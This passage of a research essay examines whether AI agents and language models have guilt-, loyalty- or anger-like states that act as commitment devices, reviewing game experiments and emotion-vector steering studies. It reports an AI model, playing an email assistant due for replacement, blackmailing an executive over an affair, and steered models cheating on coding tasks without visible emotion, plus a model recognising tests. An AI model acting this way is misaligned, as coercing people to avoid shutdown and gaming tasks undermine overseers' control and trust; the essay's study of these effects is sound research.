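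| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was therefore a reliable sign that it would cooperate. Claude's apologies also carried some information, since it cooperated only 41% of the time when it had cheated its partner and didn't apologise. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. After both players had defected, it cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it didn't (94%).

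The models' stated reasons poorly predicted what happened next. When Mistral had cheated its partner and said it wanted to repair trust, both players defected in about 49% of the following rounds and both cooperated in 23%. When Claude gave the same reason in the same situation, both cooperated in about 74%.

Claude's apologies also depended on whether its partner had apologised before. After cheating its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the earlier round, but 23% if only Claude had. This resembles the attentive guilt in the simulations by Pereira and colleagues, although Claude may just have inferred that apologising wasn't helping it. Gemini apologised after its own defections whatever its partner had done before.

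### Apologies with compensation

In another 480 games, a model that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty. The table shows the results after the model had cheated a cooperative partner, with 30 games for each model. The last two columns cover only games in which the model took on some of the penalty.

| Model | Games in which it paid | Average payment | Model then cooperated | Victim then cooperated |
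|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Gemini's results suggest that payment can help persuade a victim to cooperate. In the 22 games where Gemini apologised without paying, it always cooperated afterwards, but its victim defected 18 times. In the eight games where it paid, the victim always cooperated. However, Gemini chose when to pay, so those games may have differed in other ways. Claude's results show the opposite pattern, with both players cooperating in 3 of the 14 games where it paid and 9 of the 16 where it didn't.

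Compensation of this size could also discourage cheating, if a model expected to give it. A model that cheats and then compensates the victim by GPT-5.5's average amount ends up with a penalty of 4.4. Mutual cooperation would give it a penalty of 2 in two versions of the game and 5 in the third, so cheating would leave it worse off in those two versions and slightly better off in the third. But the compensation was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because it changed the penalties shown to the models but affected no later score, and the game ended after their next choice.

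Some of the defections may also have been mistakes. The researchers called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes proposed that both players choose Option A as a way to cooperate. In one game it made this proposal and gave 2 points in compensation, and then both it and its partner defected. Mistral made a similar proposal in all 30 compensation games where its partner had cheated it, and then chose Option A every time. A model that confuses the two options can defect by mistake after promising to cooperate, so the low rates for Claude and Mistral don't necessarily show that their apologies were tactical.

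Each model played only copies of itself, so it is hard to separate how well a model apologises from how readily it forgives. In the compensation games, GPT-5.5 defected in 2 of the 60 cases where its partner had just cheated it, while Mistral defected in 59 of 60, so GPT-5.5's apologies might have worked much less well on Mistral.

### Repair without restraint

These experiments test only guilt's second function. The models hadn't chosen to cheat anyone; the researchers told them that they had, so the results can't show whether the prospect of guilt would have stopped them. Other evidence on restraint is discouraging. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found that leading models readily broke promises that researchers had assigned to them.

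Even the evidence for repair can be explained without guilt. The prompt described a repeated game, so a model that calculates its payoffs could apologise and cooperate to earn more in later rounds. To rule this out, researchers could tell the model that only one round remains and see whether it still makes up for the harm. They would also need to observe several more decisions to see whether the effect lasts. Some people in Ketelaar and Au's experiment were still more cooperative a week later.

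Testing for restraint requires a different experiment, in which the model can choose whether to cheat. In the guilt formula described earlier, a trustee feels worse about keeping the money when the other player expected more. Researchers could keep the payoffs the same, tell a model in some games that its partner expects $8 and in others that she expects $4, and make clear that the two will never meet again. A model with something like guilt should keep the money less often when its partner expects $8. A model that follows a rule about keeping its word, or one that only maximizes its own payoff, should act the same in both cases.

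### Staying with a partner

Loyalty is easier to define than to test. An agent is loyal if it stays with a partner even when it would benefit from leaving, usually because a better partner has appeared. Research on partner selection comes close to testing this, but it mostly studies agents leaving bad partners.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses agents that learn how often to cooperate while a fixed rule decides whether they keep their partner. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperated, and otherwise each gets a new partner at random. If agents instead always stay or always switch, learning leads the whole population to defect.

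Out-for-Tat can make cooperation profitable because a cooperative agent gets to keep cooperative partners. Suppose defecting always earns an agent *c* more in the current round, and a partner's cooperation is worth *b*. When agents play two rounds before each update to their policies, they learn to cooperate more if

*b* × variance > 2*c*,

where the variance measures how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating.

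For example, suppose half of the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, which gives a variance of 0.16. An agent that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who cooperates half the time on average. If it cooperates, it may keep a cooperative partner, and its partner in the second round will cooperate 66% of the time on average. This is enough to encourage cooperation if *b* is more than 12.5 times *c*. Longer games make the condition easier to meet. But if all the agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and cooperating has no advantage, because every new partner is like the old one.

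Agents don't need to become attached to their partners for this to work. In the two-round game, the opposite rule, which keeps a pair together only if both defected, encourages cooperation just as much by trapping defectors with each other.

The two rules don't test loyalty either, because the agents don't decide whether to stay. Russell and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents learned when to leave and settled on Out-for-Tat as a way to avoid exploitation. But staying with a cooperative partner is normally in an agent's interest. In the example above, a partner who has just cooperated will do so again 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a random replacement, so an agent gives nothing up by staying.

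To test for something like love, researchers would have to offer the agent a visibly better replacement, such as one that cooperates 95% of the time. They should also make the existing partner's investment depend on whether that partner expects the agent to stay, just as Ann would leave her job only if she thought Bob was unlikely to leave her. An agent trained only on its own reward will tend to learn to accept the better offer, unless a reputation for leaving makes future partners invest less. If the agent refused the better offer even when nobody else would find out if it left, that would be much better evidence of loyalty than staying with the best partner available.

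## Do language models have internal states that work like these emotions?

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotions such as anger and desperation, and changing those patterns changes what the model does. But researchers haven't found that these emotions persist in the assistant, as a grudge would have to.

Answering a question about how they felt made the models in *Outraged AI* punish more. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking inside a model instead of asking it how it feels.

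### How to find an emotion vector

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found Claude's emotion vectors in four steps:

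1. They had Claude write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, including "angry", "vengeful", "guilty" and "loving". It wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, with instructions never to name it.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
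4. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed the main directions in which that activity varied, because those directions probably reflect something other than emotion.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. If angry stories average (5, 4) and all stories average (2, 1), the difference is (3, 3). If the second number varies a lot in neutral dialogues, the last step sets it to zero, leaving (3, 0).

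The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, though the rest of the message stayed the same.

Another person's conduct can also activate these vectors, which is the first mark of a commitment-like state. One user asked for help getting young, low-income players with high-spending habits to engage more with a mobile game. The "angry" vector was active while Claude considered the request and less active once it had refused. The players were the ones at risk, so this resembles GPT-4o's readiness to punish on other people's behalf.

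However, the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. The researchers found separate vectors for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but none specific to Claude. An active "angry" vector might therefore just mean that Claude is writing an angry character's lines.

### Steering a model towards blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as the model's typical activity in the layer being steered.

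In one test, Claude played Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learns that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. These are the rates at which Alex blackmailed him at a strength of 0.05:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
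| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The researchers used an early version of the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, states that the released version rarely behaves this way. That is only partly reassuring because, according to Sofroniew and colleagues, the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

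Anger had a less regular effect. As steering towards "angry" got stronger, the blackmail rate rose until a strength of about 0.025, then fell. At 0.1, Alex told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret to threaten Kyle.

### Does anger bind the model to its threat?

Blackmail involves a commitment problem like the one Shavell and Spier studied. Once Kyle has replaced Alex, revealing the affair won't bring Alex back, so Kyle has reason to doubt that a calculating Alex would do it. He should take the threat more seriously if he thinks Alex would reveal the affair out of spite.

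The very angry Alex didn't make a threat, even though it seems to have this kind of spite. A threat also has to give Kyle a way to avoid the harm, and Alex exposed him before he could do anything. Alex acted like the angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe*, who rejected offers they should have wanted.

Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. Or the model may have planned well enough but now wanted to hurt Kyle more than it wanted to survive. The results for "calm" somewhat support their explanation. Strongly steering away from "calm" also often led Alex to email the whole company, so immediate disclosure doesn't seem to be specific to anger.

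Steering may be part of the reason, because the researchers applied the vector throughout the test, so the anger couldn't fade if Kyle gave in. By contrast, in the model by Battigalli and colleagues, a large enough concession removes the anger.

The lower strengths don't show that anger binds Alex to a threat either. They made Alex more likely to threaten Kyle, but the blackmail rate doesn't measure whether Alex would carry out the threat if Kyle refused. Researchers could test this by having Kyle refuse in some runs and comply in others. If anger worked as a commitment device, Alex would reveal the affair when Kyle refused, even with nothing left to gain, and keep it secret when he complied.

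### Can the other side detect the state?

Steering can change a model's behaviour without changing its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. In some of the runs steered towards "desperate", its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but produced outbursts in capital letters.

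An opponent who sees only a model's messages could therefore miss a state that is driving its decisions. A developer could monitor the vectors directly, but the state can't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to hide them.

### Does the state last?

Jones's anger has to last long enough to get him to court on the day of the hearing, but Claude's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words it is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a furious character during a friendly conversation, the vectors track the character's anger and may return to the assistant's own tone afterwards.

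The researchers also looked for a more lasting state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions or talked about something unrelated. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But its responses to ordinary documents were weak, and the strongest were to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

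Claude can still recover an earlier emotion. Language models have an attention mechanism that lets them draw on earlier text at each step. In one test, a user wrote that things in his marriage had been "really hard" lately in one version of a message and "really good" in the other, then described the same anniversary party in both. The difference in the "happy" vector between the two versions was small through most of the description but large just before Claude replied.

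Recalling an emotion at the right moment could work as well for commitment as feeling it all along. Jones doesn't have to stay furious for three months, as long as seeing Smith's name on the court papers makes him angry enough to go. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be a mistake to expect such states to persist in models that can look back at earlier text. So the lack of continuous anger doesn't by itself rule out the third mark.

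But the anger would have to return when the offender did, and be strong enough to make the model accept a loss. There is some evidence for the first part, because when a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again. However, this was the person's own emotion, while a grudge is an emotion towards someone else. In a better test, a partner would betray Claude, then return after a few pages of unrelated work with an offer that Claude would gain by accepting.

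In one test, the "loving" vector became more active before Claude's reply in all eight conversations, including one with a user who had called its last answer a waste of time. Steering towards this vector made Claude more likely to go along with users' false beliefs. The target of the emotion matters here because Frank's kind of love keeps someone with a particular partner, whereas this looks more like warmth towards whoever is speaking.

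A language model can recall nothing from a past conversation unless someone has saved it. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model's activity resets when a conversation ends, and explores restoring emotion vectors later as a form of emotional memory. A diary like the one in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy software could also remind a model of a betrayal. In both cases, whoever controls the record can delete it and so end the grudge.

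### Is a stricter standard needed?

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) argues that Claude's vectors are not emotions, even in a functional sense. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude's vectors only change what it is likely to write next. They would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion-like states caused a sustained change in attention, processing speed and responses.

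They are also suspicious of how consistent the vectors are. Brain-imaging studies haven't found that each human emotion has its own reliable pattern of activity, so a fixed "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what fear is than a state of being afraid.

The commitment theory doesn't require much of this. If Jones reliably goes to court, it doesn't matter whether his anger produces the same brain activity each time. The objection about duration is more relevant, because a state that affects only the next few words won't sustain a threat.

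Goldenberg and Gross are less convincing when they deny that the vectors narrow Claude's attention. They argue partly from the fixed structure of the model's computation, but what a language model attends to within that structure depends on its current activity, so steering could change it. Researchers could measure whether a model steered towards "angry" attends more to an offender's past behaviour and less to what the model would gain by making peace.

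### Steering in strategic games

Steering has given much less orderly results in the strategic games discussed earlier, which offer a more direct test. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 small models towards six emotions in seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. They set the games in scenes from Diplomacy, the computer game StarCraft II and various jobs.

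They measured how much steering changed the models' choices, as a share of the largest possible change, and how far the choices moved, on balance, in the direction expected of people. If a responder considers ten offers and steering reverses four of its decisions, the size of the change is 0.4. If people with that emotion would be expected to make all four reversals, the human-like change is also 0.4. If two reversals go in the expected direction and two go the other way, the human-like change is zero.

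The researchers also steered the models in random directions. These are averages across the games for four of the models, which reasoned step by step before choosing:

| Model | Emotion: size | Emotion: human-like | Random: size | Random: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.376 | 0.061 | 0.384 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.283 | 0.067 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.014 | 0.245 | 0.003 |
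| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.252 | 0.001 |

In all 23 models, a random direction changed these choices slightly more than the emotion vectors did, so most of the effect seems to come from disturbing the model, regardless of the emotion. This is less of a problem for the blackmail results, where steering towards "desperate" and "calm" at the same strength had opposite effects.

The emotion vectors had a more human-like effect on many responders in the ultimatum game. For one model, Zamba2-2.7B, 0.338 of the total change of 0.481 was human-like. This is encouraging for the commitment theory, since rejecting a low offer is its standard example of a costly threat. But the score combines all six emotions, so it doesn't show that anger in particular made responders reject more offers.

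Some effects were the opposite of those seen in humans. In the escalation game, bidders keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already put in. Steering changed Qwen2.5-0.5B's choices in this game by 0.424, with a human-like change of −0.014. Lin and colleagues describe such results as reversals, but a value this close to zero mostly shows that the changes had no consistent direction.

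Reasoning didn't cancel the effects of steering. In 18 of the 23 models, emotion vectors changed choices more when the model reasoned step by step. Random directions did the same in 19 models, so longer reasoning may give any disturbance more chances to affect the answer.

The steering may not have produced the intended emotions. In a separate check, the researchers steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and had them choose a label for their current emotion. Even at the most effective strength, steering towards anger made "anger" the leading label in only 29 of 88 layers, and steering towards fear made "fear" the leading label in only 7. Claude is much larger than these models and may represent emotions more clearly, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

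### Anger and sticking to a choice

A commitment device should keep an agent on a course even when the agent would gain by leaving it. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, found something that looks a little like this in a gambling game. An agent drew 100 cards, choosing one of four decks each time. Two decks paid $100 a draw but lost money overall because of penalties, while the other two paid $50 a draw and made money overall.

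The researchers had the model write a scene that would make someone angry, without naming the emotion, and kept the scene in its prompt throughout the game. They didn't use steering.

On average, emotion had no significant effect on how well agents played. Angry agents were more likely to keep the pattern of their first 20 choices in the next 20, but this difference was significant only for GPT-oss-20b. Anger also led one type of agent to settle on a deck (choose it three times in a row) about 11 rounds earlier when running on Qwen2.5-7B, but later when running on GPT-oss-20b.

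Sticking with a losing deck resembles the second mark, but the game has no wrongdoer to deter, and an agent that sticks with any early choice is only being stubborn. The experiment also can't show that anger lasts on its own, because the scene was still in the prompt at the end. Removing the scene halfway through would show whether the effect lasts without it.

### Copied from human text

Sofroniew and colleagues think Claude learned its emotion vectors mainly during pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human writing. An angry customer writes a different email from a satisfied one, so representing anger helps predict the next word. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and it draws on what it has learned about people to play that role.

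The evidence for this is fairly good. The emotion vectors had similar patterns of activity in Claude before and after assistant training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) also reports that the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions appears in a model before such training.

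Other companies' models organise emotions in much the same way. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that the main way emotion vectors differ in two open models correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The correlations were as high as 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. How well the vectors reflected the intensity of emotions depended on which model had written the stories.

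These similarities show that models learn how emotions relate to each other, but not that the emotions affect each model's behaviour in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that even a simple program for representing the meanings of words might show a similar structure. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test steering, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) acknowledges that its results don't show whether the vectors affect behaviour.

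If models learned these states from human writing, the evolutionary argument explains why the writers had emotions, but not why the models have these states. Anger may have persisted in humans because it changed how others behaved. A model trained to predict the text of an angry email isn't rewarded for frightening the recipient.

A temper copied from human text could still work as a commitment device. A proposer who knows that a model will reject an offer of $1 has reason to offer more, wherever the model got the habit. But nothing in pretraining adjusts the temper to the situations in which it is useful. Fiction probably contains more dramatic revenge than grievances quietly dropped, so a model might learn to retaliate even when retaliation deters nobody.

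Later training could make that adjustment, but in Claude it seems to have had the opposite effect. After assistant training, the "spiteful" and "obstinate" vectors were less active, while "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active. That is sensible for an assistant, but spite and obstinacy are the traits that would make its threats believable.

Further training could also help show whether a model's anger is only a copy. Researchers could train the same model separately in two sets of games, one where opponents can detect its temper and make better offers because of it, and one where they can't. If only the first set strengthened the "angry" vector's tendency to make the model reject offers even at a loss to itself, the training would have selected anger for its effect on others.

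## When is a retaliatory policy anger, and when is it only a strategy?

If an agent retaliates only when it expects to gain by it, its retaliation is a strategy. If it keeps retaliating even when that leaves it worse off, it may be angry or just following a habit. Tit-for-tat would defect after every defection by its opponent even if doing so lowered its own payoff, yet few people would call such a simple program angry.

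Researchers need some idea of what anger is before they can tell it from habit. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theorists mostly agree on the typical characteristics of emotions but not on what emotions are. The main theories treat them as feelings, evaluations or motivations.

### What does anger require?

On the simplest view, anger is a conscious feeling, so an agent that experiences nothing can't be angry, whatever it does. The psychologist William James thought this feeling was our awareness of changes in our bodies. He concluded that we feel angry because we strike, rather than the reverse. The philosopher John Dewey objected that anger would then never cause anyone to strike. If James were right, anger would also be useless for making threats credible, since we would feel it only after striking.

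Most theorists now think that emotions usually involve conscious experience but don't require it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018). A few influential researchers still identify emotions with experiences. If they are right, none of the tests below can show that a machine is angry. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this question by claiming only that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as an emotional person would, and they say this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything.

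Evaluative theories hold that being angry with someone requires judging that he has wronged you. The philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum think the anger is that judgement, while many psychologists think such an evaluation, which they call an appraisal, causes the anger. On either view, an agent that registers only that its partner defected isn't angry, because it has no concept of being wronged. A language model that describes an offer as unfair comes closer to making such a judgement.

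A person can sincerely judge that someone has wronged him and have no urge to do anything about it. Solomon, who held that anger is a judgement, replied that the judgement contains a desire, but critics think this stretches the word "judgement" so far that his theory becomes trivially true.

Motivational theories of emotion start from the urge to act. The psychologist Nico Frijda described emotions as states of readiness to act that have "control precedence", meaning they take priority over a person's other aims. They interrupt what the person was doing, persist through interruptions, and restrict what the person notices and remembers. Scarantino builds on this idea in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, where he treats anger as a system that prioritises attacking, with the goal of removing an obstruction. Its function is to respond to offences.

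Scarantino illustrates the difference priority makes with two men who meet an escaped tiger at a circus. Both believe the tiger is dangerous and want to get away, and both run. Regular Matt forgets where the nearest exit is, mistakes a shadow for another tiger and tramples a child. Twin Matt, a marine trained not to feel fear, remembers the exit and picks up the child on his way. They have the same beliefs and desires, but only Regular Matt is acting out of fear.

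Someone could have exactly the preferences that Battigalli and colleagues use to represent anger, with a high θ, and act on them without feeling angry. He would reject the same offers as an angry responder and deter low ones just as well. Their formula therefore predicts what an angry person will choose, but it can't show whether someone who chooses that way is angry.

Scarantino also argues that an emotion doesn't aim at its own removal. If fear only made people want to stop feeling afraid, someone facing a tiger could take a calming pill instead of running away. The same point creates a problem for Frank's comparison of anger to a tax. Suppose Jones would pay $150 to be rid of his outrage over a $200 theft. Letting the theft go costs him $350 in total, while going to court costs $300, so he prosecutes. But if a $20 pill would end the outrage, he could take it, drop the case and lose only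 $220. A thief who knew about the pill could rob him safely. If anger makes Jones want Smith punished, not just want to feel better, he has no use for the pill while he is angry, and his threat is more secure.

The neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson look for features that don't depend on anyone reporting a feeling. They expect an emotional state to persist after the event that caused it, to vary in intensity with matching effects on behaviour, and to affect many kinds of behaviour. Goldenberg and Gross set a similar standard that doesn't require a body or conscious feelings. For example, they are willing to call it fear when a threatened group's collective attention narrows and its decisions speed up, even though this fear isn't located in any single body.

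Evolutionary theories also require anger to have a particular history. On one common version, anger is a program that natural selection built because it helped our ancestors deal with conflict, so a trained machine can't have it, however angrily it behaves. The main reply is that other processes can also give a state a function. Scarantino defines an emotion's function by the past effects that explain why the emotion exists, but he counts cultural selection as well as natural selection. Reinforcement learning could arguably count too, if an agent kept its hostile state because the state had changed how offenders behaved. Pretraining on human text doesn't obviously meet this condition, because it doesn't reward a model for deterring anyone.

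### Seven tests

The tests below compare a calculating strategist, an agent with a fixed habit and an angry agent. They assume that the agent loses something each time it retaliates, since otherwise all three might behave the same way. The table gives the predicted results.

| Test | Calculating strategist | Fixed habit | Angry agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last round is known | Stops retaliating | Carries on | May carry on |
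| Retaliation gets more expensive | Stops when the price exceeds the future benefit | Carries on at any price | Retaliates less, but still pays more than the future benefit |
| Nobody will know who retaliated | Retaliates only if the harm itself is useful | Carries on | May still retaliate |
| The harm was accidental | Retaliates if that would prevent more accidents | Carries on | Retaliates less than after deliberate harm |
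| The offender apologises | Forgives if the apology predicts better behaviour | Carries on | Calms down if it accepts the apology, perhaps slowly |
| The agent moves to an unrelated task | Works as usual | Works as usual | Is harsher or more distracted for a while |
| Researchers remove the hostile state | Retaliates as before | Retaliates as before | Retaliates less, though it remembers the offence |

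A known last round and secrecy mainly help distinguish strategists from the other two. An agent that gives something up to retaliate in secret probably isn't doing it for its reputation. But an agent might be angry and still not retaliate in secret, because if anger is a way to bargain for better treatment, there is little point in hurting an offender who will never learn why.

Raising the cost of punishment is a better way to identify a habit. If an agent punishes 80% of the time whether punishing costs $1 or $9, it probably isn't weighing the price. But a habit can include a rule about prices that the agent learned in training, so researchers should also test prices the agent has never encountered.

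Anger and strategy can both make an agent retaliate less after an accident or an apology, so this pattern doesn't easily distinguish them. A strategist responds this way because a deliberate offence is better evidence than an accident that the offender will do it again, and an apology may be evidence that he won't. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing agents in the last round of a game. Suppose an agent can pay $2 to take $6 from someone it will never meet again. A strategist keeps the $2 whether the harm was deliberate or accidental, and whether or not the offender has apologised. If an agent pays after deliberate harm but not after an accident or a sincere apology, future benefits can't explain the difference.

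An agent that retaliates could still be following a rule such as "punish people who mean harm and aren't sorry". One way to test this is to tell the agent that it has blamed the wrong person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being angry with Tom for bad-mouthing you to a colleague. If you learned that he hadn't done it, your anger would probably end, but occasionally it would outlast your belief that he had wronged you. An agent that was only following the rule would stop retaliating immediately. If an agent's hostility faded gradually after it accepted its mistake, that would look much more like anger than like a rule about guilt.

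To test whether anger spreads, researchers need a task that has nothing to do with the offender. For example, a partner could cheat a language model, and the model could then grade a stranger's excuse for a late essay. Goldenberg and Gross note that anger makes people more sensitive to violations of norms, so an angry model should be less willing to accept a doubtful excuse. But the record of the cheating would be in the prompt, and unpleasant text might make the model's next answer unpleasant without any anger. As a comparison, researchers could have the model proofread a story containing the same words before it graded the excuse.

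Removing the internal state is the most direct test, but it's easy to remove too much. A strategist also needs an internal record of who cheated and an estimate of what the cheater will do next, and would stop retaliating if researchers erased them. Researchers should therefore check that the agent can still report the offence accurately and predicts the same behaviour from the offender as before. They should also subtract random directions of the same size for comparison, because in experiments by Lin and colleagues, random steering disturbed small models' choices as much as emotion vectors did.

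### Four retaliators

The next table applies the tests to four kinds of agent: tit-for-tat, a policy that learned through reinforcement learning to retaliate, the models in *Outraged AI* that paid to punish strangers, and Claude when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it towards anger. "Not run" means that no experiment described in earlier sections ran the test on that kind of agent in a way that could settle the question.

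| Test | Tit-for-tat | Learned retaliator | Punishing models | Steered Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Habit | Not run with costly retaliation | Not a strategy | Probably not a strategy |
| Rising cost | Habit | Not run on learned punishment | Closer to habit | Not run |
| Secrecy | Habit | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Accident or intent | Habit | Not run | Not run | Not run |
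| Apology | Habit | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Unrelated task | Has no other task | Not run | Not run | Related experiment only |
| Hostile state removed | Has only a memory | Not run | Not run | Run more clearly for desperation |

The answers in the first column follow from tit-for-tat's rule, so they don't require an experiment. Tit-for-tat retaliates even in the last round, however much it loses by doing so. It responds to accidental and deliberate defections in the same way, and it keeps retaliating after an apology until its partner cooperates. Its only internal state is a record of its partner's last move, so it has no hostility that could be removed and tested separately from its memory of the offence.

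Agents that learn to retaliate through reinforcement learning are harder to classify because the answer can depend on when researchers test them. If retaliation stops earning points, an agent that is still training will stop retaliating, as a strategist would, while one with fixed parameters may continue as if from habit. Neither result would show anger. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues also adjust to a partner during a game, so researchers would need to test them both within a game and across training.

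The models that punish in a one-shot game can't be calculating future benefits. They respond only weakly to the price of punishing, which looks more like a habit than anger. It isn't quite a fixed habit, though, since the price had some effect on the two reasoning models.

Other experiments have tried tests similar to two of the missing ones, but with different models and games. GPT-4 returned to cooperation when researchers told it that its partner sometimes made mistakes, and the models that Ufeoshi and colleagues tested often cooperated with a partner that had apologised. A purely strategic agent could have done both, because those games gave it a reason to plan for later rounds. Combining the two tests with the one-shot punishment game would be much more informative.

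Claude comes closest to anger under motivational theories of emotion. When strong steering towards "angry" led it to expose Kyle's affair, the urge to hurt him seems to have taken priority over its aim of surviving, much as Frijda would expect. Its email to the company also accused Kyle of destroying what the company stood for, so the steering may have produced a judgement that he had done wrong as well as the urge.

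Scarantino accepts that drugs or direct manipulation of the brain could set off an emotion without the usual appraisal, so on his view a state started by steering could still be an emotion. A more serious problem is that the steering never stopped, so the experiment can't show whether an apology or proof of Kyle's innocence would have calmed Claude.

Claude could also blackmail without any sign of anger. Steering it away from "nervous" increased blackmail too, and in those runs it sounded confident and showed few moral reservations. In one, it called its use of leverage "strategic excellence". So we can't tell an angry Claude from a cold one by the rate of blackmail. Unpleasant emotion in general doesn't explain the rate either, since steering towards "sad" and steering towards "happy" both reduced it.

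Sofroniew and colleagues found that hostility could affect choices unconnected to any offence. They had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. When they steered Claude towards "hostile" while it read the descriptions of half the activities, the scores of those activities fell by an average of 303 points. Under the standard Elo formula, if Claude used to choose an activity over a given alternative half the time, it would now do so about 15% of the time.

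This doesn't yet test spread, because the researchers added the vector to the activities they were measuring, at ten times the strength they used to increase blackmail with the "desperate" vector. A better test would steer Claude while it dealt with Kyle, stop, and then see how it treated somebody else. The removal test is also incomplete. Steering away from "desperate" eliminated blackmail, which suggests that desperation contributed to it. To show the same for anger, researchers would have to let someone wrong Claude, wait for it to retaliate at a loss to itself, and then subtract the "angry" vector.

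### Is anger itself a strategy?

Some theorists would reject the contrast these tests draw between anger and strategy. They could argue that retaliation evolved because it was advantageous, and that anger is how people carry out the strategy. Anger makes people retaliate without having to calculate the value of deterrence, just as hunger makes them eat without having to calculate how many calories they need.

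Anger often behaves as this account predicts. People retaliate less against someone who will soon have power over them, and they forgive faster when they value the relationship. Anger can even benefit the angry person when nobody has done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer who has lost his receipt and shouts at a blameless shop assistant, intimidating the assistant into accepting the return.

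In *Demystifying Emotions*, Moors argues that all behaviour, including emotional behaviour, comes from striving for goals. On her theory, an emotional urge to act results from weighing the expected value of the available actions. An angry person would then be acting strategically himself, whether or not evolution had also shaped anger as a strategy. He would still be calculating, though he may do it quickly and badly, and his goals might include getting even.

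The most obvious objection is that evolution doesn't plan anything. Even if anger spread because it deterred people, Jones isn't trying to deter anyone when he goes to court. He is about to leave town, and he wants Smith punished. A strategist in his position wouldn't go if someone proved that prosecuting Smith would have no effect on future thieves, but an angry man still would. A potential thief needs to know which of these Jones would do, and can't learn it from the evolutionary history of anger.

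Calling anger a strategy in the evolutionary sense also makes "strategy" too broad to be useful here. Tit-for-tat, a wasp's sting and every policy produced by reinforcement learning would all count as strategies. We would still need another word to distinguish an agent that stops retaliating when retaliation no longer benefits it from one that continues.

People sometimes make mistakes in anger, such as staying angry with someone they know is innocent. These mistakes don't prove that anger isn't a strategy, because a rule can be a good strategy on average even if it fails in particular cases. But a person whose anger follows such a rule isn't adjusting his behaviour to the case in front of him.

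Moors's version is harder to dismiss, because anyone can describe revenge as a goal that Jones is pursuing efficiently. The best argument against it is Twin Matt, who wants revenge just as much as Jones and would also go to court, but without losing sleep or forgetting his other plans. Moors could answer that the two men differ because Jones has more goals in play at once or less time to think. This disagreement is testable, since on her view giving an angry person more time and better information should make him behave more like his unemotional twin.

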